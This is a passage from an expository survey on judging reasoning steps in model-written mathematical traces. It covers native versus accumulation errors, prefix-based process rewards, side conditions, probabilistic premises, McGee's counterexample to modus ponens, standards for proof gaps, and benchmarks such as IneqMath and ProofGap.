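| 5. So p and q have 2 as a common factor, which contradicts line 1. | Inference | 1, 2, 4 | Line 1 |
| 6. So √2 is not a fraction. | Conclusion | 1 to 5 | None |

The proof is valid because each line follows from the lines it uses, and line 6 no longer depends on the supposition in line 1. But a grader who scored each sentence for truth would mark line 1 false, because no numbers p and q fit it, and could not make sense of the next four lines, which describe these nonexistent numbers.

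A prompted model may track these roles poorly. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models struggled when reading sentences with "might" or an unreal "if", which describe possibilities instead of facts.

### Good steps from bad lines

A step can follow validly from a false line, as when a model misreads the denominator in the fraction problem and then does the algebra correctly. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call the misreading a *native error* and the later lines *accumulation errors*, which are steps that are correct in themselves but have at least one incorrect premise.

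To tell the two apart, Mukherjee and colleagues attach a premise list to every step. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and from which nothing can be removed without making it unverifiable. A model finds the list, and the checking then runs in three stages:

1. A model looks at the step alone for mathematical mistakes.
2. A model sees the step with its premises, and nothing else from the trace, and judges whether it is consistent with them.
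3. A program follows the premise links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but rests on a step that is wrong.

They tested this on traces that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for school and competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and when two of the authors checked 71 of them by hand, they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. Finding premises was fairly easy. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises, and 86% of the steps it named were premises. Asking for all the premises at once worked better than asking about each earlier step separately, which led models to include the premises of premises.

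Judging errors was harder. The next table shows the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly in grade-school traces with wrong answers, first given the whole trace so far and then given premise lists the models had generated.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole trace | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, whole trace | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
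| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, partly because a program identifies them from the premise links, whereas a model given the whole trace had to recognise them itself. The method also raises more false alarms, because a missing premise makes a good step look unsupported. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition problems with right answers fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, enough to make it worse overall on that set. The method therefore suits models that can find premises reliably.

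### Scoring steps and scoring prefixes

Many graders avoid the question of inherited errors by stopping at the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They consider the correctness of steps after an error ill-defined, because those steps inherit the error, so they label *prefixes* instead. A prefix is the question plus every step up to some point. Its label is 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the labels along a trace can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

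One of their examples asks for the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The trace's third step chooses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which are not distinct, and its fourth step adds them to get 14. Their model put the probability of an error at 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94 for the prefixes ending at each of the four steps. The addition in the fourth step is correct, so a grader that judges each step alone could pass it, but the prefix still contains the repeated 2. The final answer is correct despite the error, because replacing the two 2s with 4 gives the best choice, 3, 4 and 7, without changing the sum or the product.

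Jia and colleagues trained this model on final answers alone, treating a trace as only as good as its worst prefix. Their first attempt took the highest error probability in the trace as the prediction for the whole. This failed because the last prefix contains the entire trace and is enough to predict the answer, so the model learned to output nearly zero until the end. They then used a weighted average,

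P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

Here p_t is the estimated probability that prefix t contains an error, and a smaller α gives more weight to the highest values. For three prefixes at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is about 0.52 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Every prefix has some weight, so the model's estimates for early prefixes always affect P.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged 40.2 on a benchmark for finding first errors, compared with 38.1 for the best of the five rivals trained for comparison. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct traces. On the hardest problems, the method located the first error in only 11.3% of flawed traces. The training also assumes that a trace with a right answer has no errors, which is false in the example with the product of 84. In a separate experiment that started from human labels, replacing a fifth of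 the good traces with flawed ones still labelled good lowered the average only from 64.3 to 62.0.

Whether a step follows from its premises is as clear after an error as before it, so the claim that later steps have no well-defined correctness seems too strong. Suppose a trace has an error in part (a) of a problem and then solves an unrelated part (b). Prefix labels mark both parts as wrong, while a list of premises shows that part (b) doesn't depend on the error. Prefix labels take less work to produce, though, and they are enough to find a trace's first error.

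They also fit badly with traces that correct themselves. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting whatever the trace has retracted and grading the argument that remains, though they only sketch this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows a prefix to recover. Its model estimates a *break* probability, that a step spoils reasoning that was good, and a *repair* probability, that a step fixes reasoning that was bad. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is in good order after step t, then

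g_t = g_{t−1}(1 − break_t) + (1 − g_{t−1}) repair_t.

Suppose g is 1 and a step has a break probability of 0.9, which lowers g to 0.1. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, g rises to about 0.82.

Repairs are hard to learn from the human labels used here because the labellers stopped at the first error. The model has to learn about repairs mostly from final answers, which can be right because two mistakes cancelled out. The training set for final answers was filtered to try to remove such cases, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

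### Ways to lose truth

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, sort the failures of reasoning steps into six types. They found all six in 2,429 traces from ordinary benchmarks and from attacks designed to derail a model. In their example, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. Reading "half" as "twice" gives a total of 144, which follows from the wrong premise. Arguing that the two-month total must halve because sales halved in May is a fallacy, and adding 48 and 24 to get 62 is a miscalculation. Other types, such as repeating the same check forever or drifting away from the question, can occur without any false statement.

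These types are too broad to help much with mathematics, where a bad step can look exactly like a good one. A well-known example starts from a = b:

1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b

If a and b are both 1, line 4 becomes 2 = 1. Lines 1 to 3 are correct, but line 4 comes from dividing both sides by a − b, which is valid only if a − b is not zero. A requirement that must hold before a rule applies is called a *side condition*. Writing out the premises exposes the mistake, because they would have to include both a = b and a − b ≠ 0, which contradict each other.

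Other errors come from treating an operation as reversible when it isn't. To solve √(x + 3) = x − 3, one can square both sides to get x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, which simplifies to (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, so x is 1 or 6. But when x is 1, the left side of the original equation is 2 and the right side is −2, so only 6 works. Squaring preserves truth, since equal numbers have equal squares, so the algebra correctly shows that any solution must be 1 or 6. Claiming that both are solutions is an error because it assumes the squaring can be reversed. A grader should therefore mark that final claim as wrong, not the squaring.

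A step can also fail to preserve truth by dropping an earlier supposition. "Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k, so n² = 4k², which is divisible by 4. So the square of any whole number is divisible by 4." Everything before the last sentence is correct, but the last sentence extends a result proved only for even numbers to all whole numbers. It is false for 3, since 3² = 9 is not divisible by 4. Long traces that try several cases are especially prone to this error, because the word "suppose" may be hundreds of lines above the place where the case should have ended.

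A general claim can be false even when many examples support it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A step from those forty true cases to the conclusion that the formula always gives primes therefore doesn't preserve truth. Checking cases does preserve truth if the cases cover everything the conclusion is about, so the premises should include a claim that there are no other cases.

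A word can change meaning between two lines. Suppose five students score 10, 10, 10, 10 and 100, and a trace contains this argument: at least half of any class scores at or above the average, the average here is 28, so at least half of this class scored 28 or more. Only one student did. The first premise is true if "average" means the median (the middle score), but the second uses the mean (the total divided by five), and no single meaning makes both true.

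A step is harder to judge when its wording is ambiguous. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from the statement that you must. Their answer key marks this as valid, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and answered that it doesn't follow, because "can choose to" implies that taking care of your health is optional. That answer is correct if the phrase is read that way. A grader should decide what the wording means before judging the step.

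Failures are hardest to catch when they end in a true statement. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, the correct value, but striking out the twos in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, when the value is 1/2. Errors can also cancel across lines. For example, someone working out 7 × 8 + 4 might write 7 × 8 = 54 and then 54 + 4 = 60, reaching the correct answer through two false equations.

The test for truth-preservation doesn't help here. 16/64 necessarily equals 1/4, so there is no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, and the step passes whatever rule the reasoner used. The grader has to test the rule itself, by applying it to other numbers or replacing the numbers with letters. Labels based on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given line will tend to reward steps that reach a true result by a bad rule.

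### Premises that are only probable

So far we have treated premises as either true or false, but a reasoner is often only fairly confident of them. A statement's *uncertainty* is one minus its probability. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

If twenty premises are each 98% probable, their uncertainties of 0.02 each sum to 0.40, so the bound guarantees only a 60% probability that all twenty are true. The probability is that low when no two premises can be false together. It is about 67% if the premises are independent, and 98% if they are either all true or all false. With fifty such premises, the uncertainties sum to 1, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

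Premise lists also help here, because a line near the end of a long trace might use only three uncertain premises. The bound is then 94%, however many other lines the trace contains. But the list must go back to the original premises, since a line that follows from one earlier line can still depend on twenty facts before it.

Harman (1984) points out in *Logic and Reasoning* that a rational person's beliefs are inconsistent. People know they are fallible, so a rational person ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, and that belief can't be true along with all the others. Similarly, someone may have good reason to accept each line of a long calculation and also good reason to think it contains a mistake.

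Uncertainty can accumulate even if the starting premise is beyond doubt, because the reasoner may make a mistake. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter considers a thinker who starts from one justified belief and makes a very long series of competent inferences, knowing that people usually go wrong somewhere in a series that long. Someone with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. Schechter concludes that the thinker isn't justified in believing the final conclusion, even though no mistake occurred.

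This is a problem for the natural principle that competent deduction from a justified belief always gives another justified belief. If the principle held at every step, the final conclusion would be justified too, so Schechter argues that the principle must fail at some step. One could reply that each step does preserve justification, and that the evidence of fallibility then removes it. Either way, a grader could correctly pass every step of a trace whose author should still have checked the result before believing it.

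### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

Vann McGee, the logician who does not accept modus ponens in full generality, has an argument that the rule itself can fail. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, restate it with basketball teams. The Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics are the only finalists in a tournament, and the Lakers are far ahead, with the Celtics a distant third. Suppose their chances are 75%, 20% and 5%. Then consider this argument:

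- If the Warriors lose, then if the Lakers lose as well, the Celtics will win.
- The Warriors will lose.
- So if the Lakers lose, the Celtics will win.

The first premise is certain, because there are only three teams. The second is 80% probable. By Adams's bound, if the inference is valid, the conclusion must be at least 80% probable. But if the Lakers lose, the Warriors will probably win. The Lakers lose in 25 of every 100 cases, and the Celtics win in only 5 of those 25, so the conclusion seems to be only 20% probable.

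Some defenders of modus ponens reply that "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which logicians call the *material* reading. The conclusion then means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win, which is 80% probable, exactly as the bound requires. But Holliday and colleagues describe this reading of "if" as almost universally rejected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will flip a fair coin. Most people would say that "if someone flips the coin, it will land heads" is 50% probable, but on the material reading it is 95% probable, since it is false only if someone flips the coin and it lands tails.

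Others object that McGee has shown only that someone can be confident of the premises without being confident of the conclusion, not that the premises can be true and the conclusion false. This objection is fair but incomplete. If the rule always preserved truth, and the probability of an "if" sentence were the probability that it is true, the bound would apply and the conclusion's probability could not be as low as 20%. So anyone who defends the rule this way must deny that the probability of an "if" sentence is the probability that it is true.

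A more promising reply distinguishes premises that are settled from premises that are merely likely. Once we learn that the Warriors are out, only the Lakers and the Celtics remain, and the conclusion becomes certain. On this view, modus ponens is safe when the premises are established, but not when they are only probable and one "if" sits inside another. The inner "if" may also change its meaning, covering only cases in which the Warriors lose when it is inside the first premise, but all cases when it stands alone. The argument would then have the same fault as the one about the average score.

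This doesn't undermine ordinary uses of the rule, such as inferring that the lights are off from the shop being closed. A grader needs to be careful when a step in a trace goes from "if A, then if B, then C" to "if B, then C" using a premise A that is only likely.

### How models judge conditionals and modals

Holliday and colleagues tested how 29 models available at the time judged inferences with "if", "might" and "must". When answering directly, the best model judged 89.5% of the uncontroversial inferences correctly, and writing out their reasoning helped most models. On McGee's argument, the models that did best elsewhere all said, when answering directly, that the conclusion must be likely. Many models also contradicted themselves by treating "might not" and "not must" as equivalent but accepting an inference in one wording and rejecting it in the other. Holliday and colleagues suggest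 that models learn a pattern from simple sentences and apply it too widely.

Ozeki and colleagues found another inconsistency in 2025. Models often rejected the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted" but accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". GPT-4o judged 94% of inferences about obligation and permission correctly when their content agreed with common sense, but only 72% when it didn't (for example, when a premise was that nobody is obliged to care for their children). Such sensitivity to content is a serious weakness in a grader, which has to judge whether a line follows even when the line is false.

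In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". One invalid inference in the test goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both A and B". If A and B are independent and each is 60% likely, the chance of both is only 36%. Opus 4.7 rejected this inference at least 99% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the premises described two people at one event, but only 56% of the time when they described one person doing two things.

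Hasan and colleagues' main result is that only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. They score each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores low. Negated questions don't explain the result, because only 10 models beat chance when those questions are left out. But negation does lower the scores of some strong models. Opus 4.7 scored 57% with all questions included, but on questions without negation it accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones. The wording of the negation also matters, since in English "Is it not correct that…?" often invites the answer yes. Sonnet 4.6 got 79% of negated questions right when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 18% when they used "not correct" or "not valid".

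Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and read only the first word of the answer. Their results therefore apply to a grader that gives an immediate verdict, and they don't show how well the same models judge a step after working through it. Even the strongest models did much worse when asked "Does this not follow?", which is a practical reason to ask a model grader "Does this follow?" instead.

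### Steps that are reasonable without preserving truth

Even when a step preserves truth, a reasoner still has to decide whether to take it. Harman distinguishes implication, a relation between statements, from reasoning, the process of changing one's beliefs. Modus ponens is about implication, so it doesn't require someone who believes "A" and "if A then B" to go on to believe "B". If "B" is absurd, it may be better to give up one of the premises.

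Suppose a model calculates a car's speed by dividing 300 kilometres by 0.05 hours, and correctly gets 6,000 kilometres an hour. A good reasoner would write "that can't be right" and go back to look for the mistake in the time. A grader who expects every line to follow from the one before could wrongly penalise that remark, even though it is the most useful line in the trace.

Harman adds that there is often no point in drawing a valid conclusion, because a finite mind should not fill up with trivial consequences of what it already believes. He also allows that people may sometimes live with a contradiction they can't resolve, as long as they keep it isolated. He suspects that logic has some special connection with reasoning, but admits that his own attempt to explain that connection failed.

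If reasoning is more than following implications, a step can be reasonable without preserving truth. The inference from "the lights are off" to "the shop is closed" is invalid, because the shop could be open during a power cut. But suppose the shop is closed half the time, its lights are always off when it is closed, and they are off only 1% of the time when it is open. Then seeing the lights off makes it about 99% probable that the shop is closed. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to diseases, and programmers from a crash to a bug. Harman goes further, saying that for creatures like us, inference is in a sense always inference to the best explanation.

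A grader should check whether the evidence in such a step supports the conclusion as strongly as the trace claims. Dark windows justify concluding that a shop is probably closed, but not that it must be closed, so a later line that drops the "probably" is also unjustified. The reasoner should also have considered the obvious alternatives. Whether the step is justified also depends on context. Forty primes in a row are a good reason to conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime and to look for a proof, but they don't justify that conclusion in a proof.

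New information also affects these steps differently. Adding premises can't invalidate a valid deduction, but someone who learns that the whole street has lost power should stop inferring from the dark windows that the shop is closed. The original step wasn't necessarily a mistake, so a grader should judge it by the evidence on the page when the reasoner took it.

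## Deciding when a step is too large

Looking for counterexamples will never catch a leap that preserves truth, so a grader needs a separate test for size. Here is a short proof that n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) is not a perfect square when n is at least 2:

1. Let p be the largest prime that is no greater than n.
2. Then 2p > n.
3. So p is the only number from 1 to n that p divides, and p divides n! exactly once.
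4. Every prime divides a perfect square an even number of times, so n! is not a perfect square.

Every line is true, and the last two follow easily once line 2 is established. But line 2 is given no justification. It depends on how far apart primes can be, and is usually justified by Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime between m and 2m when m is greater than 1. If 2p were no greater than n, there would be a prime between p and 2p, so p would not be the largest prime up to n.

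Whether line 2 is too large a step depends on the grader's standard. A grader might ask whether the step reduces to basic rules, whether the intended reader could fill the gap, whether a published theorem supports the step, or whether the writer could fill the gap on request.

### Reducing a step to basic rules

In its strictest form, the first rule requires every line to apply a stated rule of a formal system, the standard a proof checker enforces. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, explains why this is too demanding for ordinary proofs. Hardly any published proof meets it, so most of what mathematicians think they know would count as unjustified. In its loosest form, the rule requires only that some chain of basic steps exists. Line 2 then passes, but so does the claim that n! is never a perfect square, stated without proof.

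Most mathematicians hold a view between these two, which Hamami calls the standard view: a proof is rigorous if someone could *routinely* translate it into a formal proof. It goes back to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who wrote under one name. Everything turns on "routinely", and Hamami reconstructs what a reader does when checking a step:

1. She breaks the step into immediate inferences, meaning ones she can judge valid without putting anything in between.
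2. She checks that each immediate inference fits a rule she already has.

Her rules go well beyond modus ponens. Mathematical induction, for instance, is a single rule for anyone with the usual training, although it would take several lines in a bare logical system. Training therefore makes larger steps immediate. On the standard view, this doesn't justify the aliens' use of Fermat's Last Theorem, because larger rules have to come from smaller ones and from established results.

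Breaking up a step means searching for a proof. For example, filling the gap between "a² is even" and "a is even" is the same task as proving "if a² is even, then a is even". (Hamami gives this as a step that a beginner may have to stop and work out, and the proof about √2 in the previous section uses it without comment.) Hamami therefore limits the search with two conditions. The search method must be common knowledge in the field, and it must be able to find the missing steps in a reasonable time. A lemma that would take a typical mathematician several days to prove fails. Line 2 passes for number theorists and probably fails for first-year students, so we can't apply the standard view without specifying the reader.

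### What the intended reader can fill

Mathematicians leave gaps in proofs on purpose. Fallis (2003), quoted by Hamami, says in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* that the main reason is communication, since a proof with every detail written out is harder to follow than one that leaves informed readers to supply the obvious parts. This is a good argument for judging a gap by who will read the proof, and it explains why the same omission can be fine in a journal and wrong in a textbook.

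Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps that reach print. The philosopher Ashton considers a proof rigorous if its author's imagined audience, meant to represent all competent readers, would agree to each step. The verdict then doesn't depend on who reads the proof, but a grader has to guess what the imagined audience would accept.

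Many mathematicians expect to be convinced by a proof even if they couldn't fill every gap in it. *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) surveyed about 108 mathematicians and asked them to imagine a respected colleague saying that someone had proved a conjecture in their field. On average, they gave a 78% chance that they could fill any gap in the proof and a 92% chance that reading it would make them highly confident of the result. Only 13% were certain they could fill any gap, and 14% put the chance at 50% or less.

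Readers can also accept a gap without filling it. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe an earlier study by Weber in which mathematicians who could not see why a step followed sometimes tried a few examples or made an informal argument. For line 2, such a reader might check that 2 × 7 > 10 and 2 × 97 > 100, then move on. The reader would be right about line 2 but would not have filled the gap. A grader who applies this rule should therefore write down the missing steps, because the feeling that one could write them is unreliable. Referees have passed many mistakes in published proofs. Greiffenhagen's study of refereeing mentions a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

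### Citing a theorem

Adding "by Bertrand's postulate" to line 2 shrinks the gap to two short sentences. A grader can then check that the theorem exists, that it gives the result the trace uses, and that its side conditions hold. The condition here is that m is greater than 1, which holds because p is a prime.

A step that relies on a theorem has to name it, unless the theorem is so familiar that any intended reader would supply the name. If it were enough for a suitable theorem to exist, the bare assertion that 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵ would count as justified, because Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

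A proof can also cite a theorem that settles the whole problem. Paul Erdős and John Selfridge proved in 1975 that a product of two or more consecutive positive integers is never a perfect power, so anyone who cites their theorem can prove the claim about n! in one line. That line justifies the claim, but it would usually get no credit as an answer to an exercise, because the exercise asks for a proof from more elementary facts. A grader should distinguish between a step that the task doesn't allow and a step that is unjustified.

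### Asking the writer

The last rule comes closest to capturing justification, because it depends on whether the person who took the step had a reason for it. Suppose we ask the student who wrote line 2 why it holds. The line was only terse if the student replies with Bertrand's postulate and the two-sentence argument, but it was a leap if the student replies that there are lots of primes.

Mathematicians may apply something like this rule without saying so. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reports a study in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly written by either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author, plausibly because they trusted a colleague, but not a student, to know the missing steps.

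The rule has a serious weakness for language models. A model that guessed line 2 may still produce a good argument for it when asked, because the request starts a new search. The reply therefore doesn't show that the model had a reason when it wrote the line. This matters less if the reply becomes part of the trace, since the grader can then judge the longer proof as it stands.

The following table applies the rules to line 2, to line 3, and to a "proof" that consists only of the claim about n!.

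| Rule | The claim alone | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line applies one formal rule | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Some chain of basic steps exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A first-year student could fill the gap | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A number theorist could fill the gap | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The line names a theorem that supports it | Fail, but would pass with Erdős and Selfridge's theorem | Fail, but would pass with Bertrand's postulate | Fail, though it hardly needs one |
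| The writer can fill the gap on request | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply |

The first two rules do not distinguish between these steps. The student rule gives the verdicts most graders would want, but the number theorist could prove the whole claim unaided and so would pass every step. A rule about readers works only when the chosen reader is weak enough to need a proof. A model grader that is much better at mathematics than the people who read its verdicts creates the same problem.

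### How much mathematicians disagree

Experts don't all draw the line in the same place, so graders can't simply copy them. Inglis and Alcock tested a claim that philosophers and education researchers used to make, that mathematicians agree almost perfectly about which arguments are proofs. They showed six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students, who judged each one valid or invalid. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes but disagreed a good deal about the other three. They split six to six on one of these, which they believed someone had submitted to a mathematics journal.

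Some of them explained their objections aloud. One was uneasy about the phrase "By the properties of e" because it had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Another expected the argument to work but couldn't tell which definitions of e and the logarithm it started from. Both thought the result was probably fine, so they were objecting to the size of a step.

Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the split. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others noticed, in which case pointing it out should produce agreement. Alternatively, mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof must spell out. A larger study supports the second explanation. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about one argument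 in undergraduate calculus. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which also looks more like a difference in standards than in attention. But people dislike reversing a verdict they have just given, so their refusal to change is not conclusive.

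However, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on the typical ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that agreement was above 98% on three of the arguments, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted a visual one. Weber's slides include a published computer-assisted proof of a formula for π that consists of a single command to the program Mathematica, which leaves a gap no reader could fill by looking at it.

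Experts agree about standard arguments and plain mistakes, and disagree mainly when a step relies on something unstated or uses an unusual method. When two human graders disagree about such a step, a third vote will produce a label but may not resolve the disagreement. The graders should first be told which reader to assume and which results the writer may use.

### Separating errors from gaps in AI-written proofs

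One response is to stop using a single "incorrect" label. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and prompted the same model to check them. The checker had to sort every problem it found into one of two classes:

- A *critical error* is a false statement or a fallacy that breaks the argument. The checker stops examining whatever depends on it, but still examines independent parts of the proof.
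- A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The checker assumes the conclusion for the sake of argument and carries on.

The model then revised its proof in response to the report, and the cycle repeated. The procedure solved five of the six problems.

Line 2 as written is a justification gap. If the trace had instead said "p is never more than 4 below n, so 2p > n", the line would be a critical error, because the largest prime up to 28 is 23, which is 5 less than 28. The conclusion, 2p > n, would still be true. Fixing a gap requires adding text to the existing argument, whereas fixing an error requires a different argument.

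The labels are less clear when nobody knows whether the missing steps exist. A checker that can find neither a proof nor a counterexample will report a gap, even though the step may be false. "Justification gap" should therefore mean only that the trace has not shown the step to be true, not that the step is true but badly explained. When the checker passes the lines after a gap, its verdict is conditional on the unproven step, as it would be for lines under a supposition, so a proof with even one unfilled gap hasn't been verified.

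*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities that gives an idea of how common these faults are in solutions with right answers. Each problem is to find the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so it has a short final answer. One model judge checks the answer, and four more check the working for conclusions drawn from special cases, logical gaps, unsafe rounding and faulty calculation. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks.

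A step can reach the right answer from a special case without justifying it. For example, a solution might find the smallest value of a/b + b/c + c/a for positive a, b and c by setting all three equal to 1, which gives the correct answer, 3. This shows that the sum can equal 3, but not that it can't be smaller. The missing argument is that the three fractions multiply to 1, and the average of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean, so the sum is at least 3.

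Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. Even leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, scored below 10% when a solution had to pass every judge, and the largest drop from answer accuracy was 65.5 percentage points. Mistakes by the judges could explain some of that drop. If four judges each independently failed 5% of flawless solutions, about 19% of flawless solutions would fail. That is far too little to explain a drop of 65 points, so most of it probably reflects real faults in the working. The models are now old, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

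### Training models to fill omitted steps

Gaps matter for training too, because models learn from solutions that experts wrote for other experts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls such a gap a *thought leap*. It assumes a function V that is true of two adjacent steps when the move between them is detailed and sound enough. There is a leap between steps k and k+1 when V(s_k, s_{k+1}) is false, and a bridge is a sequence of new steps inserted between them so that V is true of every adjacent pair.

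This leaves the question of size inside V, which has no definition beyond "sufficiently detailed". In practice, the training data settle what counts as a leap:

1. Take worked solutions with at least six steps from an existing collection, ScaleQuestMath, cut at double line breaks.
2. Delete one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps, and one to three from longer ones. Always keep the last step.
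3. Leave about a fifth of the solutions whole, so that the model also learns when nothing is missing.
4. Train a model to find where the deletions were and to write the deleted steps.

This produced 588,000 training examples and a 7-billion-parameter model called CoT-Bridge. For this model, a leap is a place where someone removed a step. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it assumes that the original solutions had no leaps and that every deleted step was needed. Neither is always true. For example, a solution may be no harder to follow after losing a line that restated the question.

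Removing steps from the training solutions in another collection, MetaMathQA, made models trained on them learn more slowly and lowered their accuracy by up to 27.83%. Running CoT-Bridge over existing collections had the opposite effect. The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the original solutions, on solutions with extra steps added at random places, and on solutions with steps added where CoT-Bridge detected a leap.

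| Model and training collection | Original | Random places | Detected leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 33.06 | 34.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 44.37 | 45.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | 53.51 | 56.26 |

The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B on NuminaMath, where the average score rose from 43.87 to 49.74. Nearly half of that gain came from AMC23, a small competition set where accuracy rose by 15.63 points. Without AMC23, the average gain would be about 3.9 points instead of 5.87.

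In one setting, random placements gave more than half the benefit, so some of the improvement comes simply from having more worked text. But placements at detected leaps did better in all three rows, which suggests that the model finds places where a learner needs help. This evidence is only about small models in training, and a solution too terse for them could still be fully justified for a mathematician.

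### Turning steps into separate proof tasks

A more exact way to examine a gap is to state it as a small theorem and try to prove it. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofGap* for the solutions to 3,015 exercises in a well-known analysis textbook by B. P. Demidovich, which gave them 26,116 theorems. They call each one a proof gap, although some of the steps are so easy that few readers would call them gaps.

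Each task consists of a list of assumptions and a goal. For line 2 of the proof about n!, the assumptions would be that n is at least 2 and that p is the largest prime up to n, and the goal would be 2p > n. The program that generates the tasks then adds 2p > n to the assumptions for line 3, whether or not anyone has proved it. Huang and Yang's checker treats a justification gap the same way, so one hard step doesn't affect the verdict on the next. Compound lines become several tasks, so "a < b < c" becomes a < b, b < c and a < c.

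Turning textbook prose into such tasks takes several translations. Language models do some of them, and programs check the form of the results. Xie and colleagues also put every task into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and had several language models compare it with the original step. People decided the cases that any model flagged. Every task comes with a proof that Lean accepted, so all 26,116 steps reduce to basic rules.

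Not all of the tasks are small, though. Lean's standard automatic tactics together proved only 11.2% of them. Three specialised provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, given eight attempts at each task, proved between 32% and 35%. General models did much better on a sample of 280 tasks, balanced by topic and length. The table shows the percentage of tasks proved within eight attempts, next to the percentage for the complete exercises the tasks came from.

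| Model | Single steps | Complete exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover 7B | 39.6 | 5.7 |
| Goedel-V2 8B | 39.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimina-Distill 8B | 35.7 | 4.3 |

Two models that score the same on single steps can differ a lot on whole exercises. On a single step, a model receives all the earlier results, but on a whole exercise it has to find them itself. Each attempt was also limited to 8,192 tokens, which probably lowers scores more on whole exercises.

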